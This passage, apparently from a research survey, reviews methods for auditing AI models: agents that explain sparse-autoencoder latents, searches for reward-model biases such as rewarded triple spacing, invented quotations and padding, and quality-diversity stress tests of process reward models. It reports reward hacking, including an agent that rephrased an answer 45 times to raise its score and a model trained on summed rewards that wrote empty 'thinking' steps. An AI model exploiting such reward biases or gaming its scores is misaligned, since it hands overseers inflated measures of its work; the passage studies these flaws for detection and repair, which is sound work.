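Parkhamchuk and Payne, writing on the forum LessWrong, report a less encouraging result. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools for testing hypotheses, sampling weaker activations and amplifying latents. On 27 latents from Gemma 2 2B, its explanations scored 81.6% on average, compared with 83.8% for Delphi, a widely used program that writes labels in a single pass, and 67.6% for explanations written by hand by interpretability experts.

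Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect the scoring method, in which a language model uses each explanation to predict which texts activate the latent. For one latent, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% at picking out activating sentences. An expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Explanations with more conditions are harder for the scoring model to apply, so adding a genuine but rarer trigger can lower the score. That would penalise the explanations that a polysemantic feature needs. This evidence is weak, as the researchers say, and comes from only 27 latents.

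The agent forgot early findings during long runs and sometimes replaced a correct explanation with a worse one. In one run it tested four theories, then rephrased its answer 45 times to try to raise its score by two points. Giving an agent its score as feedback encourages it to improve the wording of its description of a known mode, when looking for another mode might be more useful.

### Hypotheses in words, or texts in cells

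An agent revises explanations, not texts, so it depends on what its language model proposes. If SAGE started from the invented feature's ten strongest texts, it would read ten tide tables. Its four hypotheses might be tides, harbours, times of day and tables of figures. A test of the last one might produce the football league table from the earlier example, which activates the feature at 1.9. Because a tide table activates it at 10, the agent would probably treat the result as a failure and drop the hypothesis. An archive would keep the league table in its own cell and could build on it. The ten tide tables would also give the agent no reason to try bread.

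Asking for more hypotheses may not help much. When Han and colleagues raised the number of initial hypotheses from 5 to 15, the accuracy of the explanations' predictions rose only from 0.648 to 0.667, and many of the extra hypotheses were redundant.

SAGE stores every hypothesis, test text and activation, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent also logs its tests. But these logs aren't organized by a fixed set of regions, so they don't show which kinds of text the agent never tried. The Good–Turing estimate can't solve this problem, because the agent chooses each test in light of earlier results. A researcher could sort the logged texts into the cells of an archive, which would take very little work, and then tell the agent to propose hypotheses for the cells that have no tests.

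Agents are better than archive search at finding a boundary inside a cell. Sentences with "can't" and "won't" would share a cell in almost any grid based on topic and form, and the archive would keep only the stronger one. SAGE separated them by trying both. A natural way to combine the methods is to run the archive search first and give the agent an elite from every filled cell, instead of the ten strongest examples. For the invented feature, the agent would start with a tide table, a bread recipe and a page of printer instructions, and could work out how far each mode extends.

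## Reward models: scoring every one-token answer and searching for biases

With the prompt held fixed, a reward model is a feature whose inputs are answers. If a kind of answer scores well for a bad reason, language models trained on those scores can learn to give it. One group of researchers looked for such answers by scoring every possible one-token answer. Another had a language model write descriptions of suspicious patterns, then tested whether adding each pattern to an answer raised its score.

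Only gaps between scores carry meaning, because most reward models learn from pairs of answers that people have compared. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ is

1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))),

where r is the score. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.5 to 92%.

### Every token as an answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had each of ten open reward models score every token in its own vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This gave about 256,000 answers for each model built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for each built on Meta's Llama 3, including words in many languages, word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. Nine of the models ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard,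 and the tenth was the best-ranked model with two billion parameters.

Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The Gemma-based one put "LOVE" first, closely followed by "felicity" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). The Llama-based one put "freedom" first and also scored "imagination" and "Opportunity" highly. The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring answers were mostly slurs, profanity and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's were mostly code fragments such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues suggest that the first pattern comes from training for harmlessness and the second from training for helpfulness, but developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to check.

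To compare the reward models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of Wikipedia topics. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 topics, and the reward models scored the same topics as answers to a similar prompt. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, which means they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. Between a reward model and the human ranking, the average was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs.

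Changing the prompt to ask for the *worst* thing ever did not simply reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored badly on both prompts, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, eight of the ten models had scores that varied more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative words. When it asked for the worst thing, five models showed the opposite pattern. This could matter for safety training. Human raters usually choose the better of two answers, so reward models trained on those choices may be poor at telling a bad answer from a terrible one.

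Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis with sentiment held constant. For the prompt about the "best" thing, the number of models with a significant frequency effect fell from ten to two, which suggests that sentiment explained most of the effect. For the "worst" thing, the number rose from seven to eight, so on that prompt the models seem to score common words higher regardless of sentiment.

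The most troubling result is that the reward models gave low scores to some identity groups. EloEverything's users ranked "Black people" around 200th, whereas the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. Words for gay people were also near the bottom of the Llama-based model's token list. Christian and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that these words appear disproportionately in answers that raters rejected as unsafe, and that the reward models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves. The website's users are not representative, and they saw pictures that the models did not, but neither fact seems enough to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

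A better-tested explanation for the disagreement between "love" and "freedom" is that some of what a reward model rewards comes from the language model it started as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, extended the search to 54 prompts and found that Gemma-based reward models favoured words about relationships, while Llama-based ones favoured words about individual achievement. They then trained their own reward models on identical preference data, changing only the underlying language model. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing, and offsetting it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more.

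### Where complete coverage ends

For a given prompt, the search scores every one-token answer, so a cell with no answer above the threshold really is empty. In an ordinary archive, an empty cell may only mean that the search missed an answer. Researchers can also choose or change the behaviour descriptor after scoring, because no answer has replaced another.

However, someone still has to interpret the 256,000 scores. Reading only the top twenty tokens would have the same blind spot as reading only top-activating examples. Christian and colleagues related all the scores to sentiment and word frequency, but such an analysis finds only patterns that someone thought to look for.

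The method also becomes impractical almost immediately as answers get longer. With a vocabulary of 256,000, the number of two-token answers is

256,000² ≈ 65.5 billion.

A program that scored 10,000 answers per second would get through every one-token answer in 26 seconds. Scoring every two-token answer would take 76 days, and every three-token answer about 53,000 years. The program would have to repeat the whole search for each new prompt.

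Longer answers can also score highly for reasons that a search of single tokens would miss. Christian and colleagues adapted GCG, the token-swapping method from the section on Gemma 2 2B, to find high-scoring answers. For the Gemma-based model above, the best single token scored 4.6, while GCG found a three-token answer that scored 9.4: the asterisks that mark bold type, the word "LIFE" and a full stop. Formatting evidently adds to the score, but GCG may have missed a better three-token answer. Other patterns, such as padding, bulleted lists and invented evidence, need far more than three tokens.

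### Changing one attribute at a time

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched among full-length answers. Their search looks for *attributes*, which are properties of an answer that can be stated in words, such as "ends with the phrase 'Hope this helps!'" For each attribute A, a language model rewrites existing answers to add A while changing as little else as possible. The researchers then compute two numbers:

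R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge model prefers the version with A, counting ties as half

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, used as a proxy for human judgement. An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the reward (R(A) > 0) but makes the answer worse according to the judge (J(A) < 0.5).

The search runs separately for each of 20 topics, such as requests for political opinions or questions about made-up events:

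1. Six open language models answer prompts on the topic. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring answers.
2. The program measures R and J for each proposed attribute.
3. It discards weak candidates and keeps those closest to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
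4. A language model writes variations on the survivors, and the program returns to step 2.

Rewriting can change more than the intended attribute. To guard against this, the researchers tested the final candidates on new prompts with three rewriting models from different companies and required the effect to appear with at least two of them. If the three models' rewrites contain different accidental changes but all raise the score, the attribute itself is the most likely cause.

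### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

The target was Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases from seven of the 20 topics, and ten passed the final test. Here are four of the ten, with the range across the three rewriting models:

| Topic | Attribute added | Change in score | Judge's preference for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
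| Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from an official or agency | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| AI consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11% to 12% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a professional if distressed | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17% to 26% |

The spacing result is the strangest, and it depends heavily on the topic. When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, the average change was positive for 13 topics and negative for seven, ranging from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. The mean of the 20 averages is only about +0.07, so a test that pooled the topics would probably have found no effect. Similarly, bulleted and numbered lists had no clear effect on a broad mixture of prompts (+0.02) but a large one on how-to questions (+2.30). Topic would therefore be a useful descriptor axis in a quality-diversity archive.

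Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation bias was a special case of rewarding invented content, so they wrote a broader attribute by hand, asking for specific but false details about the made-up event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the result only 16% of the time. The search had found a real bias, but its description was too narrow, as automatic labels for features sometimes are.

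Some of the other biases are harder to interpret than the one involving triple spaces, which add no words and clearly make an answer worse. In several published examples, the original answer is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that", and the rewrite adds a sentence. The reward model may be responding more to the extra sentence than to what it recommends, even though the rewriters were told to keep the length roughly the same. Adding a neutral sentence of equal length instead would help separate these explanations. It is also debatable whether suggesting professional help to a distressed person makes an answer worse.

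### Several rounds of search against one

Wang and colleagues also tested whether refining candidates works better than proposing them all at once. They compared three set-ups, each of which tested 320 attributes per topic:

| Set-up | Initial attributes | Later variations |
|---|---|---|
| Five rounds | 64 | 4 for each of 16 survivors, four times |
| Three rounds | 64 | 8 for each of 16 survivors, twice |
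| One round | 320 (64 and four variations of each) | None |

To compare the results, they needed a measure that would not reward finding the same bias many times. Their *diversity-adjusted bias strength* first drops every attribute whose J exceeds a chosen limit and sorts the rest from the highest R to the lowest. Each description then gets an embedding eᵢ of length 1, and the measure is

Σᵢ R(Aᵢ) · (1 − maxⱼ₍<ᵢ₎ eᵢ · eⱼ).

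The first attribute counts in full. Suppose three biases have strengths of 3, 2 and 1. If the second has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and the third's highest similarity to either of them is 0.2, the total is 3 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.8 = 4. Like the QD-score, this total rises with both strength and variety, but it uses similarity instead of cells. Because it compares the wording of descriptions, the same behaviour may count almost twice if it is described in different words.

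Five rounds did best on this measure, followed by three rounds and then one. The evidence is thin because Wang and colleagues ran each set-up only once, only six topics produced attributes that passed validation, and the results appear only as plots. They call for more runs before drawing firm conclusions.

Repeated testing may also explain part of the longer runs' advantage. The one-round set-up chose its ten finalists from 320 attributes after a single test on 32 prompts, so some were probably chosen by luck and then failed validation. In the longer runs, an attribute that lasted several rounds was tested on new prompts each time. A fairer one-round search would retest its best candidates on new prompts before choosing the finalists.

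The history of the spacing bias is more direct evidence that refinement can help. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, which led to this sequence of attributes:

| Round | Attribute | R | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

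The first two attributes lowered the score, so neither was a bias, but they were stepping stones, like the baker's timetable in the earlier example. A search that kept only attributes with a positive R would have dropped this line at the first attribute.

### Planting biases to see whether the search finds them

Nobody knows how many biases Skywork-V2-8B has, so we can't tell what share of them the ten confirmed ones make up. Wang and colleagues therefore planted known biases. They used one reward model as both the target and the judge. Whenever an answer had a certain attribute, they added b to the target's score and subtracted b from the judge's. They also added random noise of size a to both, to imitate other influences on the scores. The three attributes were opening with a word like "Sure", using section headings and using lists.

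The test covered only the first step, in which a language model proposes attributes. The language model often proposed the planted attribute even when b was small compared with a. But if the planted effect was almost invisible in the scores, the language model may have proposed "Sure" openings because they are an obvious suggestion. The researchers also conclude that the proposals do not depend strictly on what separates high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. Running the test with b set to zero would show how often the language model would propose them without any signal.

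The success rate depended more on how common the attribute was among the sampled answers. It was highest when many answers had the attribute and many did not, and it fell when nearly all or nearly none did. Each rate comes from only ten attempts, so 8 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

Wang and colleagues take the test as a sign that their search probably has not missed any obvious and pervasive biases. That seems reasonable for familiar attributes found in some of the sampled answers, but the test gives little evidence about strange ones. Triple spaces appeared in none of the original answers the researchers checked, so comparing answers in the first step could hardly have turned them up. A more demanding test would plant an equally odd bias, such as a preference for answers with a prime number of sentences, and run every round of the search.

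### A complete small space or a sample of a large one

The exhaustive search can prove that something is absent, but only among one-token answers to the prompts it covers. A high score for "freedom" doesn't show how the model would score an essay about freedom. Wang and colleagues' search can't prove that anything is absent, but each bias it confirms applies to many answers. For example, anyone can test the triple-spacing bias on almost any new answer to a question about politics.

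An attribute search also finds only attributes that its language models can describe. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for superficial patterns that text classifiers could exploit. In one of the six parts of RewardBench 2, none of UNMASK's 95 candidate patterns was significant. Either that part had no superficial patterns, or it had patterns that the search's descriptions could not express. The same uncertainty applies to the 13 topics for which Wang and colleagues found no candidates.

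Checking a fixed list of known biases is simpler than searching for new ones, and it makes reward models easier to compare. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five strong reward models and found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. But a fixed list can miss biases that few people would expect, such as one involving triple spaces.

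The attribute search could use an archive whose cells each combine a topic with a type of attribute, such as spacing, wording, factual claims or layout. Wang and colleagues already merge similar attributes, but their selection step does not reserve places for different types, so several strong biases in wording could push out a weaker one in layout. An archive could also store whole answers, and the next section describes one for process reward models, which score each step of a solution.

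### Other routes

Some methods produce individual failures instead of descriptions. REFORM, which Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) present in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, uses the reward model's scores to guide a language model, token by token, toward a good answer with a low score or a bad answer with a high score. In the paper, an example counts as a failure only if the answer is unmistakably good or bad and the reward model scores it wrongly. REFORM then retrains the reward model on these failures, which improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average. The method needs no list of suspected biases, but someone would still have to sort the failures to learn how many kinds there are.

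Other researchers train a model to produce the explanations. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method that uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into readable scoring rubrics. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why one answer scored higher than another, then tests each explanation in two ways. Adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. For one reward model, 48% of explanations from the best version of RewardExplainer passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's.

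From just 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues identified six suspicious patterns in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, including padding and needless repetition of the user's text. They then added such patterns to the worse answer in existing preference pairs and retrained the reward model on these pairs. Its score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so about 70% of the improvement did not depend on knowing the biases.

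## An archive of errors in a process reward model, and what its coverage guarantees

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can show where the reasoning goes wrong. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, used MAP-Elites to look for a variety of wrong solutions that such a model scores too highly. They also worked out what a partly filled archive can guarantee about the errors it has missed.

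Their main target was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe how they chose its training data in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. One method had a language model finish each partial solution eight times and treated a step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. The other had a language model judge the steps directly. They kept only the solutions for which both methods placed the first mistake at the same step.

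The model gives each step a probability of being correct. Ranking whole solutions requires a rule for combining these probabilities, such as taking their mean, minimum or product, and the choice of rule mattered a great deal.

### Twenty-five cells of edits

Shihab and Afrin took correct solutions to school-level word problems from GSM8K, a public dataset, and edited them to make the final answer wrong. The edits usually changed the surrounding text too. The grid had 25 cells, for five kinds of edit in five sizes each. The kinds were an overconfident conclusion, extra checking steps, formal mathematical language, a quietly changed number, and repetition of the wrong answer.

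Let S(x) be the model's overall score for the original solution, between 0 and 1, and S(x′) its score for the edited one. If the edit turns a correct answer into a wrong one, its *gain* is

gain = max(0, S(x′) − S(x)).

Otherwise, the gain is zero. For example, if the correct solution scores 0.70 and the wrong one 0.82, the gain is 0.12. An edit with a gain above zero counts as an *error* of the reward model. A program checks the final answers against the dataset's, so there are no borderline cases like DeepHyperion's looped fives. The gain is also a feature, because it gives one number per edited solution. The errors are the inputs that activate it.

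For each problem, the search began with one edit of each kind and then made 40 altered versions. Each alteration changed the kind of edit or moved its size up or down by one level. A combined archive kept the largest gain found in each cell across all problems.

### Why averaging rewards padding

The main run tested 107 problems. With the mean as the combining rule, the search found 44 errors in 10 of the 25 cells, and the largest gain was 0.294. With the minimum, it found one error.

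The 44 errors came from only 18 problems, since several edits of the same solution could succeed. Many of the errors were also small. The gain exceeded 0.05 on only nine problems and 0.1 on four.

Most of the errors came from padding. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and an edit adds m steps with an average score of ū, then

change in the mean = m / (k + m) · (ū − r̄).

The mean rises whenever the added steps score better on average than the original ones. Here is an invented solution with four steps, to which an edit adds a wrong conclusion and three harmless-looking checks:

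| | Step scores | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Edited solution | the same four, then 0.5, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The model gives the wrong conclusion a score of only 0.5, but the three checks outweigh it in the mean. Adding steps can never raise the minimum. It can't raise the product either, because no step scores more than 1.

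An edit that *replaces* a low-scoring step can still raise the minimum. Zhang and colleagues found that many process reward models often give their lowest score to the final answer, which these edits change. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, there were 19 errors with the minimum, with a largest gain of 0.020, and 41 with the mean, with a largest gain of 0.232. Using the minimum therefore made the errors much smaller but did not eliminate them.

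A control experiment showed that the padding doesn't have to be persuasive. Shihab and Afrin tried five plainer edits, all of which also made the final answer wrong. The two that added empty filler or restated the goal produced all 47 errors. The other three, which changed a number, dropped a step or swapped arithmetic operands, produced none. Shihab, Afrin and other colleagues had already found in *EST-PRM* (2026) that extra steps were this model's main weakness under edits that don't affect whether a solution is correct.

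Ten filled cells may therefore represent fewer than ten different weaknesses. Each kind of edit has five cells, so the errors must involve at least two kinds, but several kinds add text and could cause errors through the same padding effect. In the terms used for polysemantic features, the archive may contain one mode spread over ten cells.

The practical danger depends on whether anyone averages the scores. Zhang and colleagues ranked solutions by the product of the scores. *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a separate study of process reward models, uses the minimum for this model because the model was trained to locate the first mistake. The 44 errors are therefore better evidence against averaging than against the model as its developers used it. A gain of 0.294 requires a correct solution that scored at most 0.706, so the largest errors involve correct solutions that the model already scored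 too low.

Adding up step scores during training is risky for a similar reason. In an example from *Stop Summation* (2025), a language model trained on the sum learned to write only "thinking" steps without solving the problem. Training on the minimum of the remaining step scores instead avoided this.

### Full coverage with tiny errors

Shihab and Afrin ran the same search on a second process reward model, from the RLHFlow project. With the mean, the search found 645 errors and filled all 25 cells, but the largest gain was only 0.005. By coverage alone, this model looks much worse than Qwen's, although its largest error is more than fifty times smaller. Raising the threshold for an error from 0 to 0.01 would empty its archive.

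The researchers scored the RLHFlow model's errors with Qwen's model, and 93% were also errors for that model. If this figure covers all 645, Qwen's model gets about 600 of them wrong. That is hard to reconcile with the search run on Qwen's model, which found 44 errors in the same number of attempts. Either that search missed most of the errors it could have found, or the researchers tested only some of the 645 for transfer.

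The program failed to read the scores of a third model, from Skywork, and recorded zero for every step, so the model seemed to have no errors. The researchers excluded the run, but it shows that a cell may also be empty because the measurement isn't working. Running a few known examples through the program before the search would catch this.

### Visited, found and repaired

Coverage can describe three different achievements, and Shihab and Afrin give each its own number:

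- *Visit coverage* is the share of cells in which the search scored at least one valid edit.
- *Error coverage* is the share in which it found an error.
- *Repair coverage* is the share for which someone has established an upper limit on the gain after retraining the model.

A visited cell may still contain an error that the search missed. Retraining the model on a known error doesn't guarantee that its cell is repaired, because other edits in the cell may still cause errors. A new search that finds nothing is encouraging, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how many errors remain.

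A search can visit every cell long before it finds the best input in each. Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, studied a simple form of MAP-Elites on strings of n zeros and ones, with one cell for each possible number of ones. They proved that the average time to fill every cell grows no faster than n² log n, whatever the scores are. No such limit exists for finding the best string in every cell. For n = 100, the middle cell alone contains about 10²⁹ strings. If only one of them scores highly and the other strings' scores don't help locate it, the search can do little better than guess.

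### What a share of cells can guarantee

Suppose a developer has retrained the reward model and established upper limits for some cells. Call the largest gain that any edit in a cell can achieve the cell's *severity*. The guarantee needs four numbers:

- ρ is the share of repaired cells.
- ε is the highest severity that remains possible in a repaired cell.
- U is the highest severity among the other cells before retraining.
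- ζ is the most that retraining has increased the severity of any of those other cells.

Shihab and Afrin prove that, after retraining,

worst severity ≤ the larger of ε and U + ζ

average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)(U + ζ)

share of cells with a severity above ε ≤ 1 − ρ.

The proof only sorts the cells into two groups. Every repaired cell is at or below ε, and every other cell is at or below U + ζ.

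For example, suppose 20 of 25 cells are repaired, with ε = 0.02, U = 0.30 and ζ = 0.05. Then at most 20% of cells have a severity above 0.02. The average severity is at most 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.086, and the worst cell's severity is at most 0.35.

In practice, U is unknown because a search finds only some of the edits in each cell. No gain can exceed 1, so 1 can always replace U + ζ. The average is then at most 0.216, which is still a useful limit, but the limit on the worst cell becomes 1, which adds no information.

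The average also weights all cells equally. Shihab and Afrin give a version that weights each cell by how often its kind of edit occurs in ordinary use. A developer who worries about deliberate attacks would still need a limit on the worst cell, because an attacker can choose the cell.

Unless every cell is repaired, the share of repaired cells can't guarantee any improvement in the worst severity. Suppose every cell has the same severity, g, and we repair all but one perfectly. The remaining cell still has severity g, so the worst severity hasn't changed, however many cells the grid has. Repairing 96% of cells therefore doesn't guarantee that the worst severity falls to 4% of its original value, or that it falls at all.

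Shihab and Afrin illustrate this with an artificial grid of 24 × 24 = 576 cells, in which they set every severity themselves. A few regions are severe, most are mild, and the worst cell has severity 1. Whenever MAP-Elites reached a cell, the program reduced its severity to 0.017:

| Evaluations | Cells reached | Worst remaining severity | Value if it shrank with the unreached share |
|---|---|---|---|
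| 200 | 29% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Between 500 and 1,000 evaluations, the search reached another 27% of the cells, and the worst severity stayed the same. At 99.8% coverage, only one cell was unreached, and its severity was still 0.15.

The experiment illustrates the theorem but is not separate evidence for it, since the program carried out the repairs by definition. It is also simpler than a real case, because each artificial cell has a single fixed severity, so one visit reveals everything about it.

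### A guarantee based on distance

A guarantee about the worst case has to cover inputs that nobody has tested. Shihab and Afrin obtain one by assuming that similar inputs have similar gains. It uses a measure of distance between edited solutions and three numbers:

- ε is the largest gain among the tested solutions after retraining.
- r is the *covering radius*. For every possible wrong solution, take the distance to the nearest tested one; r is the largest of these distances.
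- L is the *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast the gain can change. Two solutions at a distance of 1 differ in gain by at most L, and two at a distance of 0.1 differ by at most 0.1 · L.

Then

largest possible gain ≤ ε + L · r.

This holds because every wrong solution lies within a distance r of some tested solution, whose gain is at most ε, and the gain can rise by at most L · r between the two. With ε = 0.02, L = 0.5 and r = 0.1, no wrong solution can have a gain above 0.07.

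Unlike a count of filled cells, the covering radius r depends on where the gaps are. Adding a thousand tests close to existing ones leaves r unchanged, but adding a few in the emptiest region can reduce it.

For a feature inside a language model, the same reasoning could show that a cell is truly empty. Suppose no tested football text activates the feature above 0.4, every possible football text lies within 0.3 of a tested one, and L is 2. Then no football text can activate the feature above 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.0.

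Both L and r are very hard to keep small, or even to know. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method stays practical as networks grow. According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), the attention layers in language models have no finite L unless their inputs stay within a limited range.

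Even a finite L can be too large to be useful. Because of absorption, changing one word to "short" can switch off the latent for words beginning with S, so L must be large unless the distance measure counts that change as large. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) derives a similar guarantee for programs that simulate an environment and finds that it doesn't cover a wall, because the behaviour changes abruptly there. A feature that responds to one exact phrase would cause the same problem.

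The covering radius has a different problem, which is that the number of tests needed for this kind of guarantee grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) shows. Suppose each text is a point whose coordinates run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two texts is their largest difference in any coordinate. A covering radius of 0.1 then requires 5 tests in one dimension, 25 in two and about 9.8 million in ten, and sentence embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions.

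Shihab and Afrin tried the formula on Qwen's archive. They calculated the distance between two cells by adding 1 if the cells contain different kinds of edit and 0.25 for each step of difference in size. The steepest change they observed gave L = 0.46, and they assumed that retraining would achieve ε = 0.02. When they counted the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells as tested, r was 1 and the limit was 0.48, which is higher than any gain the search found before retraining. When they counted all 25 cells as tested, r fell to 0 and the limit to 0.02.

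They describe these numbers as diagnostics, not guarantees. The true L could be larger than the steepest change they observed. A radius of zero also means only that every *cell* contains a tested edit, while the theorem needs every possible wrong solution to be close to a tested edit. The attempt mostly shows how easy it is to use the distance between cells in place of the distance between texts, which is what the theorem depends on.

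### Equal budgets

Shihab and Afrin also tested whether MAP-Elites was needed at all. They gave four search methods 45 evaluations per problem and counted the cells in which each method found an error. They later ran a similar comparison on about half the problems and recorded each method's average best gain per problem:

| Method | Cells with an error, main test | Cells with an error, second test | Average best gain, second test |
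|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every cell | 48% | 48% | 0.024 |
| Random edits | 48% | 40% | 0.022 |
| MAP-Elites | 40% | 40% | 0.021 |
| Keeping only the largest gain | 12% | 18% | 0.009 |

In the main test, MAP-Elites found errors in two fewer cells than either random edits or trying every cell. The difference is small, and in the second test random edits only matched MAP-Elites. Still, these results give no reason to prefer MAP-Elites over the two simplest methods.

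This is largely because a program with 45 evaluations can try all 25 cells and have 20 attempts left, while MAP-Elites often returns to cells it has already visited. In a smaller first run with the same budget, MAP-Elites reached only about 18 of the 25 cells on an average problem.

The search that kept only the largest gain did worst, even at finding large gains. It probably kept varying one early success. This supports spreading a search over many kinds of input, but random edits and trying every cell also spread the search.

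### Repair without the archive

An archive could still be useful if its variety made it better training material. Shihab and Afrin tested this by retraining a small set of added weights in Qwen's model to score the errors lower.

After the researchers' first attempt at retraining, a new search found one error, compared with 44 before, and its gain was only 0.0012. On MATH-500, the number fell from 41 to zero. These comparisons did not match the problems and attempts before and after retraining, so the researchers designed a stricter test and fixed its main measures in advance.

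They divided the GSM8K problems into two groups, retrained the model on 20 errors from one group, and searched the other group for errors before and after retraining. The training objective was for the model to score each correct solution at least 0.10 above its edited version, and a further term kept scores for unedited solutions close to their old values.

The number of test problems with an error fell after retraining from 8 of 54 to between 2 and 4, depending on the run. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so the worst remaining error was still more than half as large as the worst one before retraining.

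Errors from other searches worked at least as well as those from the archive. The researchers retrained the model on errors from random edits, from trying every cell, and from selecting only the strongest errors. In every case 2 of the 54 problems still had an error, although each of these sets had 13 examples and the archive's had 20. Training on unedited solutions alone changed nothing. The improvement therefore came from training on errors, and the archive's variety added nothing measurable.

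However, this test could hardly have shown a benefit from variety, because all 20 of the archive's training errors were of one kind, extra checking steps. The researchers had also planned to leave out one kind of edit during retraining and test the model on it afterwards, but they couldn't because every error available for training was of that kind. So it's unknown whether retraining against one kind of error protects against another, or whether a varied archive would help if a model had several unrelated weaknesses.

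Retraining raised the chance that the model scored a correct solution above a corrupted one from 88% to between 92% and 94%, but it also made the scores less accurate as probabilities, because they went up for right and wrong solutions alike. This might not matter to a developer who only ranks solutions, but one who rejects every solution below a fixed score would have to choose a new cut-off.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) replaces a fixed list of edits with a model that learns to turn correct steps into subtly wrong ones, while the reward model learns to catch them. The mistakes keep changing as the reward model improves. But the method has no archive, so it does not record which kinds of mistake training has covered.

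Shihab and Afrin now claim only that their archive is a record of which kinds of edit someone has tried, where errors turned up, and how large they were. They say that MAP-Elites was not a better search method or a better source of training examples at this scale. The record is useful, but trying every cell would produce the same one.

### Is 25 cells a fair test?

The test is fair, and it shows that this audit didn't need MAP-Elites. It is much weaker evidence about larger archives, because the task removed most of the difficulties that MAP-Elites is designed to handle.

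The program could produce an edit for any cell on request, and Mouret and Clune had said that their algorithm, MAP-Elites, is unnecessary in such cases. The artificial grid has the same property. Picking one of its 576 cells at random each time would reach, on average, 58% of them after 500 picks, 82% after 1,000 and 97% after 2,000. MAP-Elites reached 55%, 82% and 96% after the same numbers of evaluations. Going through the cells in order would have reached all of them in 576.

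MAP-Elites does better than random sampling, however, when nobody can predict which cell a candidate will fall into. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), researchers searched for ways a simulated six-legged robot could walk, using a grid of about 15,600 cells. After a million evaluations, MAP-Elites had filled 68% of the grid, compared with 38% for random sampling. After 20 million, its fastest gait reached 0.40 metres per second, almost twice the speed of the best gait found by random sampling.

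A study with language models falls between these two cases. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *EliteReplay*, wanted to keep training from narrowing the range of ways a small language model writes database queries. Before training, they ran MAP-Elites on 1,000 questions, with 72 attempts per question. Each question had its own archive, which sorted queries by general approach and structure and included only those that returned the right result. The first eight attempts per question filled 1,132 cells in total, and all 72 filled 2,708.

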